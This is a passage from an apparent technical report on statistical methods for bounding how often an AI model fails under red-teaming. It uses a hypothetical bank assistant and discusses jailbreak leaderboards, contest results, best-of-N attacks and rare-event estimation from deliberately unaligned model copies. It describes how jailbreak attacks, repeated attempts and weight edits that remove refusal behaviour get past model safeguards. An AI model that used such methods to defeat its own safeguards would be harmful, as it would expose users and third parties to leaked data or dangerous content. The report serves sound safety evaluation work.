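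The method can also give surprising results when a model fails. One failure in 520 prompts is 6.8 times as probable at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so it favours the safer model, because a model with a 1% rate should fail about five times. When the rates compared are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure favours the worse model by 1.54 to 1. Kaur concludes that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure when failures are common, and weaker when they are rare. This compares only the strength of the two results, and at the higher pair of rates both favour the safer model. A failure that testers can reproduce also proves that the model can fail in that way, while no number of clean results can prove that it can't.

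### Why a high success rate is not enough

For an adaptive attacker, the two rates are its chances of success against an unsafe target and against a safe one, as in Kaur's earlier example of 90% and 10%. The attacker that succeeds most often against unsafe targets isn't always the best one to test with.

Suppose one attacker succeeds in 90% of campaigns against an unsafe assistant and 85% against a safe one. An unsuccessful campaign is 1.5 times as probable with the safe assistant (15% against 10%). A second attacker succeeds in 50% of campaigns against the unsafe assistant and 1% against the safe one, so the ratio for an unsuccessful campaign is almost 2 (99% against 50%). The second attacker succeeds less often but provides more evidence per campaign, because its success rates against the two assistants differ more. Five unsuccessful campaigns by the first attacker give a ratio of 7.6,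 less than Kaur's 90%-and-10% attacker gives in one.

The bank can estimate the success rate against unsafe assistants from its deliberately faulty copies. The rate against safe assistants is harder to measure because the bank needs an assistant it already has good reason to consider safe enough. When this rate is unknown, Kaur suggests using an upper limit, which understates the evidence instead of exaggerating it. Even with a good control, the attacker's success against it can overstate the chance of exposing the same fault in the real target, because the target may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

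### FAR.AI's $14,000 bound

FAR.AI's leaderboard study expresses a zero-failure result as an amount of money. Timm and colleagues built their attacks from 67 techniques, including role-play framings, text encodings and fixed follow-up messages, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. All the attacks were static, meaning they did not change in response to the target's replies.

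Trying every attack on every harmful request would have taken too many resources, so the testing had three stages for each model and domain. The first stage used 8 requests and the second used 24 new ones. An attack had to succeed on at least half of the requests in each stage to advance. The third stage used all 72 requests in the domain, and the attack had to reach FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

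| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

If we ignore the judge's misses and the similarity between attacks, finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations gives an upper bound of 0.30% on the share of combinations that are universal jailbreaks. The 100 million combinations could therefore still include as many as 300,000 jailbreaks, and an attacker needs only one. The same formula gives 0.60% for the 500 expert-guided attacks, but that figure is harder to interpret because one person's choices aren't a random sample of what experts would try.

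In Appendix B of their report, Timm and colleagues estimate what an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak. Their imaginary attacker takes candidates in random order and tries each on 8 requests. If at least half succeed, the attacker extends the test to 103 requests, and stops at the first candidate that succeeds on 75% or more. The expected cost is a product of four factors:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per universal jailbreak × correction for near-duplicates

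The last factor raises the cost when the successful attacks are variations on one idea, because the attacker has fewer separate weaknesses to find. The estimated costs range from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 in the four domains where it had universal jailbreaks, and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

For a model with no universal jailbreaks in the test, the third factor divides the number of candidates by zero, so the cost would be infinite. Timm and colleagues replace the zero with −ln(0.05), which is about 3. They do this because, by the rule of three, an expected total of up to three successes in a pool of that size is still plausible after a clean test. With 1,000 candidates, the attacker would have to try about 334 on average, at a cost of $14,200.

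It is safer to call $14,200 a lower bound on the average cost of searching at random than a minimum for every attacker. Timm and colleagues interpret it as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence, if a universal jailbreak exists. That is too strong, because the formula calculates an average and some attackers will spend less. If 0.30% of candidates worked, half of the attackers would find a working one within 231 candidates, for roughly $9,800, and about one in twenty would find one within 17, for roughly $700.

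The figure also can't show which of the two unbroken models is stronger, because it is the same for both in all five domains. It is also the same for Grok and Gemini in biology, where neither had a universal jailbreak. When Timm and colleagues varied the attacker's screening procedure, the bound stayed between $12,500 and $14,200 and the ranking of the models didn't change. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on the details of the cost formula, but this check didn't cover attacks outside the pool.

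A better attacker might need far less money. Expert guidance raised the share of universal jailbreaks from 6.3% to 77% against Grok and from 1.8% to 46% against Gemini. Timm and colleagues also left attacks that adapt to the target for later versions. They describe these attacks as powerful but often more complex and expensive. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, therefore calls the result "not a certificate of safety" and limits it to the attacks that FAR.AI ran.

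## Allowing for related campaigns and for attackers who keep trying

The bank's bound of 0.50% assumes that its 600 campaigns are independent. They provide less information than 600 independent campaigns would, because 15 of them attack each scenario, and an assistant that withstands one attempt to learn a neighbour's salary date will probably withstand the other 14. The bound also applies only to a single conversation, and a real attacker can open a new chat and try again.

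### Why 15 campaigns on one scenario are worth fewer

Suppose the assistant has a flaw that affects one scenario in 100, and the attacker always succeeds where the flaw exists. The average failure rate is then 1%. If the bank attacks 600 different scenarios once each, it has a 0.24% chance of missing the flaw. If it attacks 40 scenarios 15 times each, the chance of missing the flaw is 67%, because the last 14 campaigns on a scenario can only repeat the result of the first.

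This wouldn't matter if the bank's claim covered only the 40 scenarios it wrote. Each campaign starts fresh, so 0.50% is a valid bound on the average failure rate across those 40. But the bank wants them to represent all the ways a customer might target someone else's account, so it also has to allow for luck in which scenarios it wrote. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) likewise treats the choice of tasks as a source of random variation when the tasks are a sample from a broader domain.

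The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how much the scenario matters. It is the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between scenarios. If ρ is 0, the scenario makes no difference, and if ρ is 1, every campaign on a scenario ends the same way. With m campaigns on each scenario, the usual correction is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of campaigns divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent campaigns that would give about as much information. The formula comes from survey research, where people in the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a design effect of 1.5 widens an ordinary confidence interval by about 22%, because the width depends on the square root of the sample size.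 A zero-failure bound is roughly 3/n, where n is the sample size, so the same design effect raises it by about 50%.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Bound from effective sample size | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 600 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 250 | 1.19% | 0.82% |
| 0.3 | 5.2 | 115 | 2.56% | 1.45% |
| 1 | 15 | 40 | 7.22% | 7.22% |

The fourth column shows the result of using the effective sample size in the exact formula. The result is approximate because the formula assumes a whole number of independent trials and the design effect describes variances, not the chance of seeing no failures. Kaur therefore recommends reporting the exact bound calculated from the actual number of trials, plus a second figure from a model that includes the correlation.

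The beta-binomial model does this by giving each scenario its own failure rate, drawn from a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution. The average rate is p = *a*/(*a* + *b*), and ρ = 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). The chance that a scenario gets through m campaigns without a failure is

*b*/(*a* + *b*) × (*b* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1) × … × (*b* + m − 1)/(*a* + *b* + m − 1)

Each factor is closer to 1 than the one before, because every clean campaign makes it more likely that the scenario is one of the safer ones. Raising the product to the power of 40 gives the chance that all 40 scenarios stay clean. The bank then holds ρ fixed and finds the p at which that chance is 5%.

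The approximation supports the bank's 1% target only if ρ is below about 0.07, while the beta-binomial model supports it up to about 0.16. The beta-binomial model may not fit, however. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) measured how often repeated attacks succeeded for each of a set of forbidden behaviours, and no single Beta distribution could describe the results. Nearly every attempt succeeded for some behaviours, and none of 100 did for many others. If some of the bank's scenarios never fail and the rest share one failure rate, the bound at ρ = 0.1 is 0.95%, which is higher than the beta-binomial figure but still below the target.

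### Where to get the correlation

A record of 600 zeros contains no information about ρ, because the calculation compares the variation between scenarios with the total variation, and both are zero. The same record could come from an assistant whose failures would all fall on a few scenarios or from one whose failures would be spread evenly. Kaur's reporting template calls for either an estimate of ρ from the run or an upper limit, and after zero failures only the upper limit is available.

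The bank has to take that limit from another source, such as its practice scenarios, a previous release or the deliberately faulty copies of the assistant. The two scenarios that Jain and colleagues ran 60 times per model give a rough idea of what it might find. Each model failed far more often on one scenario than on the other, and the counts give ρ = 0.33 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two scenarios are far too few for a reliable estimate, and an assistant that almost never fails may have a different pattern, but these values make 0.1 look optimistic.

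Correlations can be much higher when the same system repeats the same task. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, so the ten ratings were worth only between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. By the design-effect formula, any number of repetitions at correlation ρ is worth at most 1/ρ independent trials, so asking one judge about a transcript ten times is a poor substitute for adding a second reviewer.

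At ρ = 0.1, no number of campaigns on one scenario is worth more than ten independent ones, so the bank gains more by adding scenarios than by adding campaigns to existing ones. Doubling the campaigns on each of the 40 scenarios would raise the effective sample size from 250 to 308, while doubling the number of scenarios instead would raise it to 500. The bank could also keep its total at 600 campaigns and run five on each of 120 scenarios, which would be worth 429 independent campaigns and lower the approximate bound to 0.70%.

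If the bank has no trustworthy value for ρ, it can report 7.2%, the figure it gets by treating each scenario as a single trial. It then doesn't have to assume anything about how campaigns on the same scenario are related, but it still has to assume that the scenarios are a fair and independent sample.

### An attacker that learns between campaigns

Under the bank's plan, the attacker keeps no memory from one campaign to the next. Suppose the bank runs another 600 campaigns with an attacker that remembers earlier ones. The attacker's chance of success changes as it learns, and the campaigns are no longer independent, but part of the calculation still holds.

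Assume that before every campaign, given everything that has happened so far, the attacker's chance of success is at least p. The first campaign is unsuccessful with probability at most 1 − p. If it is, the second is also unsuccessful with probability at most 1 − p, and so on. Multiplying these gives

chance of n unsuccessful campaigns in a row ≤ (1 − p)^n

So 600 unsuccessful campaigns rule out, at 95% confidence, an attacker whose chance of success was at least 0.50% in every campaign. A slightly longer argument gives the same limit for the attacker's average chance over the 600 campaigns, where the chance for each campaign is conditional on what happened before it.

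Neither result limits the attacker's chance of success in campaign 601. An attacker whose chance rises steadily from zero to 1% over the test has about a 5% chance of failing in all 600 campaigns, so the bank can only just rule it out, even though its chance by the end is twice the bound. An attacker that needs 700 campaigns to find a technique that always works afterwards would fail in all 600. The bank can check whether an attacker is improving by plotting its progress scores over the test, but to bound what a learning attacker achieves, it has to repeat the whole learning process. If the attacker's memory resets between scenarios, each of the 40 scenarios is a separate trial of that process, and zero successes would give a bound of 7.2% on the chance that a 15-campaign attack succeeds at least once.

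### Extending a clean test and repeating a failed one

After 600 campaigns without a failure, the bank may want a tighter bound and run 600 more. The extension doesn't distort a zero-failure test, although unplanned extensions usually distort statistics by letting researchers stop when the results happen to look good. If the assistant's true failure rate is 0.6%, the bank's bound is wrong only if the assistant gets through at least 498 campaigns without a failure, and the chance of that is just under 5%. Any test that reaches 1,200 campaigns without a failure has already passed 498, so extending the test doesn't increase the chance of a wrong bound.

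This holds only if the bank counts every campaign in the extension. If campaign 900 ends in a severe failure, the bank can't report the first 600 alone as a test with no severe failures.

Once engineers have patched the assistant against a suite's attacks, rerunning that suite no longer measures how often the assistant fails on other scenarios. Suppose 10% of all possible scenarios have a flaw that the attacker always finds, and four of the bank's 40 scenarios fail. The engineers block those four attacks, so the assistant is certain to pass the rerun. The failure rate on untried scenarios is still about 10%, but the formula gives 0.50%, and even the cautious version gives 7.2%. Rerunning the suite still checks whether old faults have returned, but testing for the remaining ones requires new scenarios. The patched assistant would have only a 1.5% chance of passing 40 of them.

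Even with new scenarios, repeated rounds give an unsafe assistant several chances to pass by luck. The bank can allow for this by deciding in advance how many rounds it will permit and dividing the 5% chance of error among them. If it permits up to five rounds, each at 99% confidence, a round of 600 independent campaigns with no failures supports an upper bound of 0.76% on the failure rate, instead of 0.50%. The bank needs a new set of scenarios for every round, and the engineers should not see the next set until they have finished their repairs.

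### Several kinds of failure at once

The bank forbids several outcomes, including revealing a balance, confirming a guess and changing an account without authority. If no severe failure of any kind occurs, the bound of 0.50% on the overall rate also applies to each kind, since no kind can be more frequent than all of them together. The bank doesn't need to correct for the number of kinds, provided that every campaign gives each kind a fair chance to appear. If the bank tested each kind in separate campaigns, it would have to calculate each kind's bound from the smaller number of campaigns that tested it.

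A problem arises when some kinds of failure occur and the bank wants to report a bound for the others. Suppose a test of 600 independent campaigns tracks 20 kinds of failure, each with a true rate of 0.5% of campaigns. Each kind has a 4.9% chance of not appearing in the test. If the kinds occur independently, the chance that at least one doesn't appear is about 64%. Reporting the ordinary 95% upper bound of 0.498% for that kind would be wrong, because its true rate is 0.5%. Most such tests would therefore produce a false claim, despite the nominal 95% confidence.

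Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, study this problem for categories of any sort, such as species at a site or mutations in a patient. Their starting point is a version of the rule of three that allows for the number of categories M:

bound on every category that did not appear ≈ ln(M/α)/n

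With 20 kinds of failure and 600 campaigns, it gives 1.0%, twice the ordinary bound. Colombi and colleagues warn that if you count only the kinds that did not appear, the bound no longer holds with the promised confidence, because chance helped decide which kinds those were. In the example, if a single kind were missing, this count would give the ordinary bound again. They derive tighter bounds that use how often the other kinds appeared, and show that no method can do much better than replacing M with the number of unseen kinds.

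They also prove that when the number of categories is unlimited, no useful bound fixed before seeing the data can hold in every case. The bank should therefore fix its list of failure categories in advance. The list can include "any other severe failure", with its own bound, but only if the judge can recognise such failures.

### From one campaign to many attempts

If an attacker has the same chance p of success in each of B independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

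1 − (1 − p)^B

At the bank's bound of 0.50%, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 4.9% with 10 attempts, 39% with 100 and 95% with 600. The last figure follows from the definition of the bound, so a test of 600 campaigns without a failure can't rule out a 95% chance that an attacker who runs another 600 will succeed. The bank would need about 29,800 independent campaigns without a failure to claim that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 1% chance of success.

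The formula overstates the risk when scenarios differ in difficulty and the attacker keeps trying the same one. Suppose three assistants each fail 1% of the time on average, and an attacker picks a scenario at random and tries it 100 times. The attacker has a 63% chance of success against the first assistant, which fails 1% of the time in every scenario. The chance is about 21% against the second, whose failure rates vary across scenarios according to a Beta distribution with ρ = 0.1. It is 1% against the third, which always fails in one scenario in 100 and never fails in the rest, because trying again doesn't help. An attacker who picks a new random scenario for each attempt has a 63% chance against all three. The bank should therefore use the full formula unless it knows that attackers care about one particular goal.

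Some researchers try to predict the success rate after many attempts from a smaller number. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit a Beta distribution to the success rates of individual harmful requests. Their formula for large N is

success rate after N attempts ≈ 1 − C × N^(−*a*)

where *a* is the first parameter of the Beta distribution and C depends on both parameters. A small *a* means that many requests almost never succeed, so further attempts add little. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

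They also show that an attack that does better on the first attempt can do worse over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text did worse than ADV-LLM on the first attempt, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. *Depth, Not Breadth* is more cautious about prediction. It tried the same kind of formula, with an extra allowance for behaviours that never break, but the formula didn't match even the paper's own results at 100 attempts, so the paper draws no conclusions beyond that number. For the bank, the more basic problem is that the method estimates the spread of difficulty from successful attacks, and the bank has none.

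Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless outcomes, 100 harmless attempts have a 39% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found a large effect of this kind when it repeated unchanged requests. The measured success rate was 100% with a check that looked only for refusal phrases, 50% with a model that evaluated the answers, and 42% with an informal manual review. Repetition still produced many real successes, so one refusal doesn't show that a model will refuse the same request next time.

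### What a failed attempt costs the attacker

Many attacks need several steps, and the risk depends on whether an attacker who fails at one step has to start again. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate how much difference this makes. They consider tests that divide a dangerous task into milestones, start an AI agent from a prepared state before each milestone and count how often it reaches that milestone. Phuong and colleagues used this method in 2024 on a task with four milestones, and two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each milestone.

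Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many attempts an agent with this record could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. An attempt is one try at one milestone.

| What happens after a failure | Attempts the record supports |
|---|---|
| The agent returns to the beginning | 169 (185 with a computer-assisted proof) |
| The agent keeps every milestone it has passed | 10 |

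The reason is easiest to see if all four milestones are equally hard. Forty runs without a success rule out success rates above 8.8% per milestone. At that rate, the chance of four successes in a row is about 1 in 17,000. Such a streak could end at any of 166 places in 169 attempts, so the total chance is just under 1%. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes, which don't have to be in a row. It has about a 0.8% chance of getting them in 10 attempts and more than 1% in 11. With 169 attempts, it would almost certainly finish.

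The gap grows with the number of attempts. To limit the risk to 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, testers would need about 1,200 unsuccessful runs if every failure erased all progress, and about 16 million if the agent kept its progress.

These figures assume that the success rates from the test remain upper limits whatever has happened earlier in the attack, which an average rate does not guarantee. Suppose a filter is down on 1% of days, and every attack succeeds on those days and fails on all others. Testers who tried each of two steps on separate days would measure a 1% success rate for each, and multiplying would give 1 in 10,000 for both. An attacker who tried both steps on the same day would succeed 1% of the time. The test also can't show whether an agent that reaches a milestone by itself is in the same position as one that starts from a prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues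 state this equivalence as an untested assumption, and cite earlier work in which milestone tests underestimated how often agents completed whole tasks.

An attacker who closes a chat with the bank's assistant still keeps what they learned from it. They might find out in one chat who employs the neighbour, and in the next when that employer pays its staff. The bank should therefore assume that attackers build on earlier chats. It can still limit what the assistant itself keeps between chats, for example by making sure that a claim to be a relative in one chat doesn't carry over to the next.

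### Breaks per message and people who succeed

Gray Swan runs public contests to break AI models, and the results show how much the success rate per message can differ from the rate per person. Its latest contest, Hazard Hunt, ran from 16 to 27 November 2026 with 24 models. The share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Below these results, the front page of Gray Swan's tracker gives separate totals for an event it doesn't name, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% of messages. These totals count 26 models. Hazard Hunt had 24, and Gray Swan's 19 challenges tested 147 in all, so the totals don't match Hazard Hunt and can't cover every challenge. It is safest to keep them separate from the Hazard Hunt figures. The rate per message is similar to the 3.4% of attempts that succeeded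 in an earlier contest, where 1.8 million attempts against 22 models produced 62,000 breaks (Gray Swan, 2025).

Only 1,179 of the 4,508 people (26%) broke a model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. All contestants together averaged about 1,260 messages each. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of at least one break. Some of the unsuccessful contestants may have sent only a few messages, but skill probably explains part of the difference too. Neither rate predicts what a determined expert can do. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that the more robust models in the first contest in 2024 took many hours to break, but that clever attackers usually managed it within about a day.

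Attackers therefore need the same treatment as scenarios, because a thousand messages from one person are closely related. The contest produced more than 157,000 breaks, but a company that had hired one of the 4,508 contestants at random would have had a 74% chance of seeing none. With ten contestants, the chance would have been about 5%. The bank's 600 campaigns all use the same automated attacker, so the bank may learn more from adding a second, independently built attacker than from running another 600 campaigns with the first.

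## Estimating or bounding failures too rare for the test to show

Suppose the bank will tolerate a severe failure in at most one campaign in a million. To rule out a higher rate by counting, it would need about three million independent campaigns without a failure. At the 28 seconds a turn that Jain and colleagues recorded, these would take about 32 years if run one after another.

Even very rare failures matter when a model is widely used. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model with a million queries a day and a failure rate of one in a million will produce a harmful reply about once a day. Testers who can't run enough trials to see such failures can extrapolate from near-failures, sample from a copy of the model altered to fail more often, or limit their claim to a precisely defined set of conversations.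 All of these methods depend on assumptions that a test with no failures can't confirm.

### Extrapolating from near-failures

An assistant that refuses to confirm a neighbour's salary date might have confirmed it once in a hundred tries at the same point in the conversation, or once in a billion. An ordinary test records a pass either way. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the difference. For each message in a test set, they measure the elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a reply to that message shows the unwanted behaviour. They then convert it to a score:

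ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p, but it spreads out very small probabilities so that they are easier to compare. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

ln(share of messages scoring above ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it to messages rarer than any in the test.

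Suppose the bank measures p for 1,000 attack messages and gets the first two rows of this table. The line through them gives the other two.

| How rare the message is | Chance that it causes a failure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | projected |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 3 | projected |

As powers of ten, the chances are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻², 10⁻¹ and 10⁻⁰·⁵, so the exponent halves each time the messages become ten times rarer. If the pattern holds, sending 1,000 messages once each has a 94% chance of causing no failures, but sending 100,000 would cause about six.

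Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, although 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method did better with more data, and 86% of the forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

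For safety, underestimates are more serious than overestimates. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these experiments measured the chance that the model would write one particular sentence, because that can be calculated in a single pass. But a model can word the same dangerous information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 replies to each request and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error was small, at 0.17 orders of magnitude, but they tested only one model and only substances for which no request in a sample of 100 worked more than half the time.

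### When the forecast is too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the same kind of forecast on real users' chatbot messages that the dataset marked as toxic. A reply counted as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest failure probability was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a forecast from 250 messages was about 60 times too low for another 2,050, a set only eight times as large.

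They trace the errors to several causes. Chance variation in the highest scores usually makes the forecast too high. If the true tail is curved, a straight-line forecast can be too high or too low. The most dangerous error occurs when the test contains no example of some rare, high-risk kind of message. The line is then fitted only to the other kinds, so the forecast is too low.

Testers can look for curvature in their scores, but the scores can't reveal a kind of attack that the test didn't include. Suppose one in 5,000 attacks on the bank's assistant exploits a confusion about joint accounts and always works. The bank's 600 campaigns would have an 89% chance of including no such attack, while 100,000 real attacks would include about 20. The other campaigns' scores would contain no information about joint accounts, however close those campaigns came to failing.

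Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model itself until its highest scores follow the line. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. But a predictable model need not be safe: in an early version of one experiment, the forecast improved while the highest chance that the model would leak a password rose from about 11% to more than 50%. They then added a rule that blocked training signals that would raise a score. A bank that retrained its assistant this way would also have a new model to test.

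To use the basic method without retraining, the bank could restore each practice campaign to the point before the assistant's last reply, draw several hundred new replies and count the failures. This works on a commercial model, but measuring a one-in-10,000 chance of failure would take tens of thousands of replies, and the bank would learn nothing about near-failures at earlier turns. Jones and colleagues also assume that the messages in the test and in use come from the same source, and they studied only attackers who don't adapt. The bank could therefore forecast only the results of more attacks of the kind already tested, and a better attacker could do far more damage.

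### Sampling from an altered model

Importance sampling makes failures common enough to count, then corrects for having done so. Angell and colleagues create an unsafe copy of the model and draw replies from it. They give each failing reply a weight:

weight = chance that the original writes this reply / chance that the altered copy writes it

Dividing the sum of the weights by the total number of replies gives an estimate of the original model's failure rate for that message. Suppose the bank's assistant could fail in only two ways at some point in a conversation, and the bank draws 500 replies from an altered copy of the assistant.

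| Failing reply | Chance from the original | Chance from the copy | Weight | Expected number in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the salary date | 0.008% | 20% | 0.0004 | 100 |
| States the balance | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 | 50 |

The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated failure rate of 0.01%, or one failure in 10,000 replies. With 500 replies from the original assistant, the bank would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

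To make the copy, Angell and colleagues compare a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference gives a direction associated with refusing, which they partly remove while the copy writes. Removing more of it produces more failures, but they become less like the original's, and the estimate gets less reliable. They therefore keep the copy close to the original by blending the two models' predictions, or by letting the original take over after the first part of a reply. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

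Angell and colleagues tried this on five small models with 313 harmful requests that used no jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most probable reply, but 74% of them got at least one harmful reply when 10,000 replies to each were sampled directly. Estimates from 1,000 weighted replies mostly agreed with those from the 10,000 direct ones. They report that their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

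This comparison can't validate the lowest estimates, because the researchers left out requests for which direct sampling had found no failures. Those requests gave them nothing to compare the estimates with. The method also produces estimates such as 5 in a trillion, for one model's response to one request. No feasible number of direct samples could check that figure, and a copy that misses the original's usual way of failing would also produce a very low estimate.

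*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. Suppose the bank's assistant has a third way of failing, which the original produces once in 1,000 replies and the altered copy only once in 100,000. The true failure rate is then 0.11%, but 99.5% of 500-reply samples from the copy would contain no failures of the third kind, and the estimate would stay around 0.01%. In a sample that did contain one, that reply would have a weight of 100 and raise the estimate to about 20%. The estimates are correct on average, but almost all of them are far too low.

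Weighting also can't correct the judge's mistakes, and false alarms distort the estimate more when failures are this rare. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, a true failure rate of one in 10,000 will look like about 11 in 10,000.

An accurate estimate for one message may be a poor guide to the failure rate for another, even when both make the same request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more persuasive. For the request estimated at 5 in a trillion, one rewording raised the estimate to 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher. Direct sampling confirmed that wording matters. In a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B answered each message 100 times and gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the most harmful rewordings.

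To go from single messages to a whole population, Angell and colleagues use the estimates from 30% of these rewordings to predict the highest risks in the other 70%, with good results. This supplies the probabilities that, according to Jones and colleagues, take a lot of compute to measure. But the random split put different wordings of the same requests in both groups, so the experiment didn't test what happens when users ask for something new.

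### From single messages to conversations

Angell and colleagues tested only single messages and models that don't reason before answering, because they lacked the computing power to do more. But they give a formula for conversations. A simulated user writes each message after reading the altered copy's last reply, and the conversation's weight is the product of the weights for each reply. The user's own probabilities cancel out because the same simulator would write to either model. The simulator could therefore be an adaptive attacker, although the result would apply only to that attacker.

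The product of the turn weights can vary widely between conversations. If each turn's weight can range from 1/3 to 3, the product after twelve turns can range from about 1/500,000 to 500,000. A few conversations might then determine the whole estimate. To prevent this, the altered copy would have to stay very close to the original, which would make failures rarer again.

Using the method on the bank's assistant would also require the model's weights, because the tester has to alter the model's internal activity and calculate the probability of each reply. If a supplier keeps them private, only the supplier can run the test. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous. The danger is smaller at the bank, where the test accounts are invented, than for an agent that can act on real systems.

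Other methods leave the model unchanged. Multilevel splitting divides the path to a failure into stages, and testers start each new round of attempts from those that reached the latest stage. If one attempt in ten reaches the next stage each time, testers can estimate a rate of one in 100,000 from five stages. According to *SCARCE* (2026), this takes about 100,000 samples in total, compared with 10 million for direct sampling. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea within a single reply, taking more samples from partly written replies that look informative.

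Splitting needs a reliable measure of progress towards failure, and *SCARCE*, a paper on multi-turn jailbreaks, points out that no natural one exists. At the bank, an attacker who accepts a harmless explanation may be one step from success or no closer than before. With a poor measure, splitting can also discard the attempts that would have succeeded and estimate a rate of zero when the true rate is higher. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports a splitting method that produces fewer of these false zeros by using the model's internal activity, which again requires access to the model. The paper also proposes a way to score estimators that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates.

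### A confidence interval for a defined set of conversations

Testers can define exactly which conversations their claim covers, rather than estimate rarer failures. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) does this with a framework called C3LLM. Each C3LLM certificate gives a calculated range for a probability, and producing one takes five steps.

1. **Write the questions.** For each harmful goal, three language models write questions that are related to the goal but less harmful, such as questions about a historical figure in the field. The researchers keep 100.
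2. **Connect them in a graph.** A program measures how similar each pair of questions is in meaning and links pairs that are related but not near-duplicates.
3. **Define the probability of each conversation.** A random process chooses five different questions in order. It is a Markov process, meaning that the chances for the next question depend only on the current state, which here includes the current question and the ones already used.
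4. **Sample and judge.** The researchers draw 50 conversations independently and send them to the target. GPT-4o judges whether any reply achieves the harmful goal.
5. **Calculate the interval.** The number of failures out of 50 gives an exact 95% interval for the chance that a random conversation from the same process would fail.

The researchers tried several random processes for choosing questions. One picked questions freely and sometimes added a jailbreak prompt. Another followed links in the graph, so that each question was related to the one before. In some tests, this process had to end with a question close to the harmful goal. An adaptive version favoured questions closer to the goal after the target answered, and questions further from it after the target refused.

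The choice of process strongly affected the result. For Claude Sonnet 4, the median interval across 40 cybercrime goals was 2.8% to 20.5% with freely chosen questions and 19.5% to 46.7% with the adaptive process. Both certificates are valid, but they cover different attackers.

C3LLM is best at showing that a model is unsafe. For DeepSeek-R1, the median interval with freely chosen cybercrime questions ran from 72.1% to 93.5%, and even the lower limit is alarming. The method is much less informative about rare failures. In the same test, Amazon's Nova Premier had a median interval of 0% to 7.1%, which is the result of 50 conversations without a failure. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% would take 3,688 conversations without a failure for each goal. Defining the conversations precisely makes the claim clearer and the samples properly independent, but it doesn't reduce the number of trials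 needed.

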